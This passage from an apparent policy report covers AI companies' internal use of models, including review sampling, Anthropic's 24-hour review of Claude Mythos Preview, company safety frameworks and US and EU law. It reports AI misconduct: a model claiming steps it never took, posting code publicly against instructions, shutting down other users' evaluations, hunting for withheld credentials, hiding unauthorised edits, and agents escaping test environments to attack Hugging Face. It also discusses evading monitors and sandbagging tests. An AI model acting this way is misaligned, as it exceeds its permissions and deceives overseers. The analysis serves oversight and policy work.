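Suppose these make up 3% of the total, or 1,200 changes a day, and each takes twice as long to check as an ordinary change. They would use 2,400 of the 4,000 daily checks. Reviewers could spend the other 1,600 on a random sample of the remaining 38,800 changes, which is about 4%. They would probably miss a single bad change outside the protected areas. But if a faulty system made 50 such changes, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one reached a reviewer, who would still have to recognise the problem.

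The company also needs a reliable way to sort the changes. An agent's description of a change is a poor basis, because a mistaken or misaligned agent could call an important change routine. The part of the code it affects is a better basis because it is harder to misstate. Code outside the protected areas can still affect training indirectly, which is one reason to keep the random sample.

AI reviewers could read everything else. They would be most useful for catching ordinary bugs and less reliable at catching misalignment, especially if they came from the same model family as the agents and shared their blind spots. The human sample would help here too, because the company could see which problems people found that the AI reviewers had missed.

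This arrangement lasts only until output grows again. Once the protected changes pass 2,000 a day, they take up all the reviewers' time, and the company must hire more reviewers, drop some changes from the protected list or make the agents wait. Making them wait gives up some of the speed the company deployed them for, and a rival that doesn't wait may get ahead. But it is the only option that keeps people in control of the most important work without depending on how fast the company can hire. A company should choose in advance, because the pressure to shorten the list will be greatest when the agents are most productive.

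### Effects that reach the public through later models

Most product rules concern what a company sells. An internal research system can affect the public even if it is never sold, because it helps determine what the company sells later. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment for this reason, and quote Amodei's remark that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

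Tests at release may show that a new model behaves badly, but not which earlier system caused the fault or whether that system also helped write the tests. Withdrawing a faulty internal model does not undo its work. The code it wrote may still be running, and the data it generated may have shaped two or three later models. The company can trace those effects only if it has recorded which system did which work, and it has to start keeping that record before it knows anything is wrong.

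The speed of progress is also hard to see from released products. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A regulator that waits for a release could therefore learn that progress has sped up only after the company has used several unreleased models to build the one it sells.

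## Reviewing a model before and during internal use

Before staff start using a new model, a company has to decide what safeguards to apply, who gets access and what work the model may do. Later, the company has to decide whether to widen that use and when to stop it. The most detailed public account of such a decision is probably Anthropic's, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company tested the model for 24 hours in February 2026 before opening it to wide internal use.

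### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic let staff use new snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that Anthropic added a step to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its own systems. For 24 hours, only a small group of testers could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code.

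Staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They had an automated auditor put the model through simulated situations, then repeated this while suppressing the model's awareness that it might be in a test. They measured how well it could evade safeguards and how well it could reason without writing anything down, and checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They also replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

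The testers found no evidence of a coherent hidden goal and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before Anthropic lifted the block. The model would make their own teams more productive, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone outside research had to agree.

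### What staff found later

Once the model was in wide use, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one case, while preparing code for an employee, the model posted it on a public web page against the employee's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user despite warnings to be careful. Early versions also searched computer memory for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One edited files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history.

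Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks, not pursuing aims of its own, so the review's main finding has held up. But the review missed the most worrying behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

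Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed so much. It was a coarse check for the most acute dangers, and the short deadline led testers to focus on blatant failures. The worst behaviour came up in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to simulate with the automated auditor. Rare behaviour takes many samples to find, and a small group of testers can't give a model the variety of work that a whole company does.

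Testers need many samples to catch rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. Suppose the rate was exactly one in 10,000, and 30 testers each collected 100 outputs in a day. Their chance of seeing at least one attempt among the 3,000 outputs would be 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26%. For a 95% chance, they would need about 30,000 outputs, or ten days of testing. Both estimates hold only if the testers' tasks resemble the ones staff will later give the model.

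A company could therefore treat a short test as permission to start small. It might let 30 people use the model for ten days, review the monitoring results, and then admit 300 people, who would produce 30,000 outputs in a day. This works only for mistakes the company can undo. It can't wait to find out through use whether a model will copy its weights to an outside computer, so it has to set permissions that block this from the start. Anthropic plans to repeat its 24-hour test for future models, with rehearsals beforehand and more testing inside the tools its staff use.

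### What company policies require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed quickly, from version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 to version 3.4 on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and Meta's policy dates from the same month.

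| Company | What brings a model or a change under review | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed | For internal models, serious misalignment and automated research |
| OpenAI | A significant internal agent that substantially advances capability, or a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
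| Google DeepMind | A model that reaches a set level of dangerous capability | Misalignment, AI research and harmful manipulation, among others |
| Meta | A change that is more than minor | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control |

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but staff may have used the model for some time before that determination. The 24-hour test is a practice that the policy's main text doesn't mention, and Anthropic could drop it without changing the policy. A separate rule, more useful for learning from mistakes, applies when Anthropic deploys such a model between its regular risk reports. The next report must explain how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

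OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity. For a model that reaches High for self-improvement, the corresponding table requires only tighter security. This gap is odd because a company will want to use a model internally if it speeds up AI research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment in internal use but considers the suggested safeguards inadequate.

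OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it had, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards for such a model. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. The rule did lead OpenAI to act before release, but the company had to work out the most important standard after the model already existed.

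Google DeepMind checks for dangerous levels of capability throughout a model's life, not only at release. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, expanded oversight of internal deployments, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Version 3.1 combined misalignment and AI research into one area of risk and added a section on governance, which the reviewer in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found thin. The policy tracker ConductAtlas reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case before broad deployment. Its summary is about approval before wide release, so it is weak evidence that staff need the same approval to start using a model.

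At both OpenAI and Anthropic, top management normally makes the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and any deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing its risks with those its competitors already pose.

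### Why one review is not enough

A review covers one version of a model doing particular work, but the version and the work soon change. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times as it learned of incidents, so staff were using versions that the 24-hour test had not covered. Those changes made the model safer, but a change meant to make a model more useful could make it less safe.

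Because the model was reliable, staff also used it more broadly, often gave it more access and checked on it less frequently. Anthropic calls it the best-aligned model it had released, but thinks it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Reviewers who only compared the model's behaviour with its predecessor's would have missed the increase in risk.

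Unlike a product launch, the point at which a team starts to depend on an internal tool usually goes unannounced. Engineers might try an agent for a week on restarting failed training runs, find that it works and leave it on. Three months later, they may have forgotten how to do the job by hand, so switching the agent off would interrupt training. The original reviewers would have had no reason to consider that disruption.

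Small changes are especially easy to miss. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no extra safety measures when it fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below its High level, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Meta similarly presumes that a model with minor changes is as risky as the original. These presumptions are reasonable for a single change, but ten changes that each raise a model's score by 5% raise it by about 63% in total (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A company that reviews only rises above 10% would miss all ten changes if it compared each version with the one before. Comparing each version with the last one it fully reviewed would trigger a new review at the second change, when the total rise reaches 10.25%.

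Scheduled reviews can catch changes that nobody noticed, but they are too infrequent to rely on alone. Anthropic's policy once required new evaluations every three months. After finishing one round three days late, the company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete would more than triple in six months.

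### When to review again

In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to meet legal requirements, OpenAI lists some events that should lead it to update its risk assessment of certain models. These include further training that materially changes what the model can do, connections to OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. A company that wants to cover all its internal use should start a new review when:

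- staff are about to use a new version or a fine-tuned copy
- a system gets a new tool, a new source of data or permission to write or execute
- someone weakens or switches off a safeguard or monitor, even temporarily
- a new group of people, or another AI system, gets access
- people stop checking work they used to check, or can no longer do it themselves
- staff report an incident or a near miss, or a monitor raises an unfamiliar kind of alert
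- researchers find a better way to draw out the model's abilities, which makes old test results too low
- small changes since the last full review add up to a set limit, or three months have passed.

Most of these events need only a quick check. OpenAI plans lighter evaluations of this kind to find out whether a model needs a fuller assessment or more safeguards. A new read-only data source might take an hour to approve, whereas permission to change training code deserves a full review. The system should keep its old permissions until the review is finished. After a serious incident, the company should pause the use before reviewing it.

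A developer can pause only some internal uses of a model, and for different lengths of time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work case by case, restarting some of it under new controls and keeping the rest on hold until it had made further changes. In August it was moving safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first. This let OpenAI restart useful work without declaring the models safe for every purpose.

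### One model in three settings

Suppose a company has a new model that is good at programming and at breaking into computers. It wants to use the model in three ways. Thirty researchers would use isolated computers to study a version without refusals or filters. All 3,000 staff would use a filtered version as an assistant. Lightly monitored agents running the model would directly change the code that trains the next model, and only five engineers could start or reconfigure these agents.

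A reviewer scores each layer of the decision from 1 for little concern to 3 for serious concern.

| Layer | Isolated research | Staff assistant | Training agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 3, as isolation is the only strong barrier | 1, with refusals, filters and monitoring | 2, with light monitoring |
| Access | 1, for 30 named researchers | 3, for all 3,000 staff | 1, for five engineers |
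| Work | 2, as the results affect decisions about the model | 2, as some of it is code that people check | 3, as changes go straight into training code |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three uses differ in risk, though they look equally risky from the averages. In its risk update, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. The company can apply this reasoning to each setting. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a harmful attempt in every setting.

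The researchers' version takes 3,000 actions a day, of which an average of 0.3 are harmful attempts. If isolation contains 99% of these, about one a year escapes it. The staff assistant takes 60,000 actions a day, including six harmful attempts. Filters and monitors stop 90% of them, and the people who use the assistant's work catch 90% of the rest, so about one every 17 days goes uncaught. Most of these would be faults in a document or program that someone can correct later.

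The training agents attempt 10,000 changes a day, one of which is harmful. If light monitoring stops 70% of the harmful changes, about nine a month reach the training code and could affect the next model. Limiting access to five engineers doesn't prevent this, and it leaves few people who might notice.

A change in one layer affects how much protection the others give, so a reviewer can't simply average them. If the researchers' version gets an internet connection, limiting access to 30 careful users no longer contains it. If the staff assistant gets permission to edit training code, a thief or an angry employee could reach that code through any of 3,000 accounts, and strong filters against weapons requests would do little to stop them.

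Multiplying the figures is better than averaging the scores, but it assumes the barriers fail independently. For example, an agent that can edit its own monitor might defeat it completely and then make many harmful changes undetected. The calculation is most useful for finding which barrier matters most in each setting and what would happen if that barrier failed.

On these assumptions, the company could approve the isolated research for as long as the isolation passes regular tests, and open the assistant to staff in stages. It should not approve the training agents as proposed. If human reviewers had to approve every change and caught 90% of the harmful ones that the monitor missed, about one harmful change a month would still get through. Reviewers could not properly read 10,000 changes a day, so the company would also have to slow the agents down or keep them away from the most important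 code.

### An oversight board and a deployment team

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Together they would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety framework and usage rules through technical monitoring and human review. Before using a system internally, companies would also test it for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and write a system card. They would share critical safety information with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

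Having two bodies makes sense because the decisions differ so much in size. A team that works with the systems every day could approve a new data source for the staff assistant and watch for small changes that add up. A board could decide whether agents may write to training code. If every change went to the board, it would either delay work across the company or stop reviewing changes carefully.

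A board's advantage over existing arrangements would depend on its powers. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can overrule them. A new board with the same limits would add little except a written record. To do more, a board would need the power to keep a use on hold until the company's directors had considered it, and most of its members should not depend on the model to meet their own targets. The people who understand the model best often do depend on it, so the board should question them but not give them the deciding votes.

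The board would also need to know where its evidence came from. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's training, too many for people to read in full. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledges that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The board should insist that people read some of the underlying records as well as the summaries, as Anthropic's researchers did.

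### How far the comparisons with other industries hold

Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature on several industries where accidents can be severe, including nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft and drugs. They focused most on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because the harm these can cause seemed most like AI's in how fast and widely it can spread and how hard it is to reverse. They found some recurring practices, which their proposals adapt to AI. Organisations assess and reduce risks under supervision, share safety information with selected people, and limit who may handle the material and for what purpose.

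The comparison with biological agents is the strongest. A dangerous pathogen can harm the public even if nobody sells it, because a worker can become infected or steal a sample. An AI model can also escape or be stolen, and both can then multiply. This is a good argument for controls inside the laboratory. But a laboratory can study a pathogen while keeping it sealed away, whereas an AI company wants to connect its model to the systems it runs on. Pathogen controls therefore suit researchers studying an isolated model much better than they suit agents that edit training code.

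Reviewing a model before staff rely on it is similar to checking a new chemical before anyone makes it in quantity, but a model needs new reviews as it changes. A chemical has a fixed structure, so a pure sample will be as toxic next year as it is today, and one thorough assessment remains very useful. Unlike a chemical, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of the records from its main set of behavioural tests.

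An AI company can widen access to a model in stages, much as pesticide researchers move from enclosed experiments to small plots and then to wider use, learning from each stage. But the limits of a field trial are easier to see than those of an internal deployment, and an internal AI system may help design its successor, which a pesticide can't do.

In all these industries, governments can set the rules and punish those who break them, but the two bodies that Stix and colleagues propose would belong to the company they supervise. Stix and colleagues say they address their recommendations to companies because their work is limited in scope, not because they judge that to be the best place to intervene. A company can adopt the same controls voluntarily, but it would decide for itself whether it had met them.

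## Working out what US law requires

AI companies in the United States no longer decide entirely for themselves how to manage the risks of internal use. California has had a law on the subject since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Several federal bills are still proposals. To work out its duties, a company has to check whether each law covers it, which duties begin only when it releases a model, and which apply to models it uses only internally.

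### Which companies the state laws cover

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later training, so a company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it has used 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered, even if it never releases the model. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reports that only a handful of models exceed it today and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

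Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This test works poorly for internal deployment, because a company that uses its models only internally may have little revenue. A company like Safe Superintelligence could use a very powerful model for years without having to publish a safety framework or tell the state about its internal use. It would have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but all three states penalize only large developers.

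### Which duties depend on release

SB 53 defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a model, whether to use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. If a company reserved its strongest models for internal use, as some OpenAI and Anthropic employees have proposed, it would never have to publish a transparency report on them.

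Other duties don't depend on release, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. But to count as catastrophic, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An internal system that manipulates millions of users to keep them engaged would probably not qualify.

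### What California requires for internal use

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Another is reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, outside assessments, the response to serious incidents and internal governance.

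The law requires the company to describe its approach and follow that description, but it does not specify what the safeguards must be. If a company commits in its framework to a two-week review before wide internal use and then skips the review, the state can seek a penalty. The state has much less to enforce if the company commits only to "consider risks appropriately".

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. The law doesn't set how many assessments the company must do or which models they must cover, so both depend largely on the company's framework.

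Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to elicit it.

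The attack on Hugging Face shows how much this definition could exclude. Most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report. If nobody was physically hurt, that duty would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and whether a test of their ability to attack software was "designed to elicit" that deception.

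The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, this is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The attorney general has sued OpenAI. However, the escapes from OpenAI's test environments would not by themselves establish a violation of SB 53, because an escape that hurts nobody may not be a reportable incident. A claim under the law would be stronger with evidence that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework or had misled the public about its risks.

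The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the recommendations need not cover the meaning of "extensively".

### Three readings of "extensively"

None of the three state laws defines "extensively", or even "internal use". Kwon and Casper point out that the threshold could depend on how long or how much a company uses a model, how far it integrates the model into its systems, or how much it relies on the output.

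The choice can make a difference of months. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees finishes a new model, and 12 researchers begin using it to analyse old experiments. On day 14 they let it choose the data for the company's next training run, a job nobody has time to do by hand. On day 90 the company opens the model to all staff, who mostly use it to draft documents. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

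| Reading | When use becomes extensive | Deadline for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | After 30 days of use | Day 30 |
| Number of users | When more than 200 employees, or 10%, have access | Day 90 |
| Dependence | When the company relies on the model for important work | Day 14 |

If the number of users determines when review is required, the model could spend eleven weeks choosing training data before anyone had to review the decision. Duration is easier to check, but it would leave a launch to all 2,000 employees unreviewed for a month, and a company might restart the count with each new version. Dependence on the model tracks the risk most closely, but it is the hardest for a regulator to see, and the company itself may not notice when it begins.

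"Extensively" more naturally describes how much a model is used than how important that use is, so a court might not adopt the dependence reading. But the law is about catastrophic risk, and a model with only a few users can create that risk. Until a court or regulator settles the question, the safest course is to finish the review by the earliest of the three dates.

In the law, the word "extensively" limits only the review requirement. The duties to manage the risks of internal use, send summaries and report incidents apply however small the use is. Kwon and Casper therefore make the gap sound larger than it is when they describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. A company can also define "extensively" in its own framework, and the state can then hold it to that definition.

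### How New York and Illinois differ

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* changed a good deal after the governor first signed it in December 2025. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so older descriptions of the law are unreliable. The amendment added summaries of internal-use risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original applied only to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The final text has no such condition.

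Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. It also follows California's law closely, but it is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table compares large developers' duties under the final texts.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
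| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Framework covering internal use | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
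| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York and Illinois use California's definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline doesn't make any more incidents reportable.

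The registration requirement applies before release, because a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without registering. A company that doesn't register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Kwon and Casper note that New York's regulator learns from registration which companies to watch, but not which models they use internally or how capable those models are. This is also true of Illinois, where companies must supply much the same details about their owners, addresses and contacts.

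New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which is stricter than California's wording and could make a vague promise about extensive use harder to defend. In Illinois, the framework and audit requirements don't begin until 2028, but the provision on internal-use summaries has no such delay, so on its wording companies must start sending summaries in 2027. Auditors will later check compliance with both the framework and the summary requirement.

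New York's law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so its reach into offices elsewhere is less certain. Crowell & Moring reason that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which in effect means every major developer. That reasoning works for public models, but an internal model has no outside users. A model that a company builds and runs entirely in California might fall outside New York's law, though a few employees using it from an office in Manhattan might be enough for the law to apply.

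### Federal proposals

On 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. No company could deploy a system without meeting these duties, but the bill defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not apply to a system kept inside the company.

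The bill would also fine a company at least $1 million a day for failing to take part, whether or not it had deployed anything, so Kwon and Casper go too far in concluding that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for purely internal systems. But the fine would be hard to impose. As Kwon and Casper explain, the department would first have to know that the company had such a system, and internal use produces few outward signs. The bill also covers only systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and the company could argue that a system it uses only for its own research doesn't qualify.

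Even if the department could collect the fine, the fine would apply only to companies that refused to take part. A company that cooperated could keep using, and even release, a system that did badly in the tests. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2938*, showed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to a Senate committee on the same day.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a newer House bill introduced by three Republicans and three Democrats on 23 July, deals with internal use more directly. It still defines "deploy" as giving third parties access, but according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), companies' frameworks would have to cover "deployment and internal-use decisions". Under the bill, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would be much more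 likely to count under this definition than under California's.

According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop or restrict its internal use of a model if a catastrophe seemed imminent. A provisional order could expire after about 45 days. A final order would normally run for no more than 90 days, though the secretary could renew it. The three state laws give their regulators no comparable power. The bill would require the very largest developers to have licensed outside verifiers, as Restrepo (2026) explains in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.

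PolicyRisk adds that the bill would stop states from creating new obligations for developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If it also displaced existing state laws, states could no longer fill any gap in the federal rules on internal use. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees in July. This bill and the Senate one will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

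Senators have also been negotiating a broader bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the government could block only releases, internal use would be unaffected, as it is under the ban in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. A duty of care could apply to internal use if it covered harm to the public from unreleased models. For now, the federal executive order on frontier models sets up only a voluntary scheme.

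### Lighter duties for research or clearer thresholds

A company might try hundreds of model variants in a month and discard most of them within days. If each one needed a documented review, researchers would run fewer experiments, including safety experiments with helpful-only models. Kwon and Casper accept that badly designed rules could burden legitimate research in this way. They also accept that companies have good reason to worry that trade secrets shared with a regulator may leak to competitors.

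The state laws do not exempt a company's own research, though New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities. Small experiments at a company therefore avoid the review only because of the word "extensively". The word's vagueness is somewhat useful because a company can match the effort to the risk, and there is no fixed number to go out of date as models improve.

But a vague threshold rewards the least careful companies. A cautious developer might review its model in the second week and accept the delay, while a competitor waits three months and argues that its use wasn't extensive until then. The attorney general would find that hard to disprove, especially if the competitor's framework didn't define "extensive". A clear threshold would also save the cautious company legal fees for working out when a review is due.

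Kwon and Casper describe two tests that would draw a clearer line. A functional test would depend on whether the company relies on a system for consequential work, connects it to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. A mechanical test might set a limit on the total computing power the company uses to run the model. The functional test tracks the risk more closely, but regulators can't easily check what companies tell them. The mechanical test is easier to verify, but it can easily flag the wrong use. At the invented company, it might catch 2,000 people drafting documents and miss the small job that shaped the next model.

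A regulator could combine the two, for example by requiring a review before a model does work that affects another model's training, or once the model has been in use for 30 days or has more than 100 users, whichever comes first. The invented company would have to finish its review by day 14. If it disputed that choosing the data affected training, it would still have to finish by day 30. Researchers could try a new variant for a few weeks without a review, as long as few people used it and nothing it produced went into another model.

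New York could adopt a rule like this without a new law, because the RAISE Act authorises the office that administers it to write regulations. But the office could not enforce the rule evenly against companies that keep their internal models out of the state.

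## Working out what EU law requires

Unlike California's law, the European Union's AI Act doesn't explicitly mention internal use. Whether it covers a model its developer uses only internally depends on definitions written mainly for products, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean. The fullest analysis is Pistillo's, from May 2026, which updates a memorandum summarised in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Pistillo calls the question open but finds a plausible reading under which the Act covers most internal deployment.

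### Why a model is not the same as a system

"Placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market for the first time. The company must supply it in the course of a commercial activity but need not charge for it. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use and for its intended purpose, either directly to the user or "for own use in the Union". A company that gives a new coding agent to its own engineers in Dublin seems to fit the second definition well.

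Under Article 2(1), the Act covers companies that put systems into service, but it covers a model only when a company places it on the market. This matters because the duties written for frontier AI apply to models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could significantly affect the EU. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. The company must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

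The duties for systems depend more on what the system does. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed some of those rules until December 2027. Writing research code probably isn't a high-risk use, so a regulator worried about an agent that does this would need to show that the Act also covers the model inside it.

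### The argument for coverage

Suppose the company with the Dublin engineers is American, and it built the agent on a model it doesn't plan to release. Pistillo's main argument would then have four steps:

1. The agent is an AI system, because Article 3(1) defines a system by how it works and not by who uses it.
2. The company puts the agent into service under Article 3(11) when it gives its Dublin staff access, because it is supplying the system for its own use in the EU.
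3. The Act therefore applies to the company under Article 2(1)(a), which covers EU and foreign providers alike.
4. Under Recital 97, a company's own model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties for models then apply as well.

The second step depends on the word "supply", which the Act doesn't define. Pistillo takes it to mean "make available", as in other EU product laws, so a company can supply itself. Although supply normally involves two parties, the words "for own use" would have almost no purpose if the Act required that.

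The fourth step would cover most internal use of frontier models, since a model needs tools and access to do much useful work. It would leave out a model that researchers study on its own. It is also the weakest step, because recitals are part of a law's preamble and can help a court interpret the articles but can't override them.

Recital 97 also supports the opposing view, since it states that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a note, though it may be the most important limit on the argument.

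The Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, uses the same test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to its FAQ, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its official position therefore covers some internal use, though less than Pistillo's reading does. Pistillo cites the guidelines as covering models used for "internal processes" but omits the two conditions, which makes the guidelines sound broader than they are.

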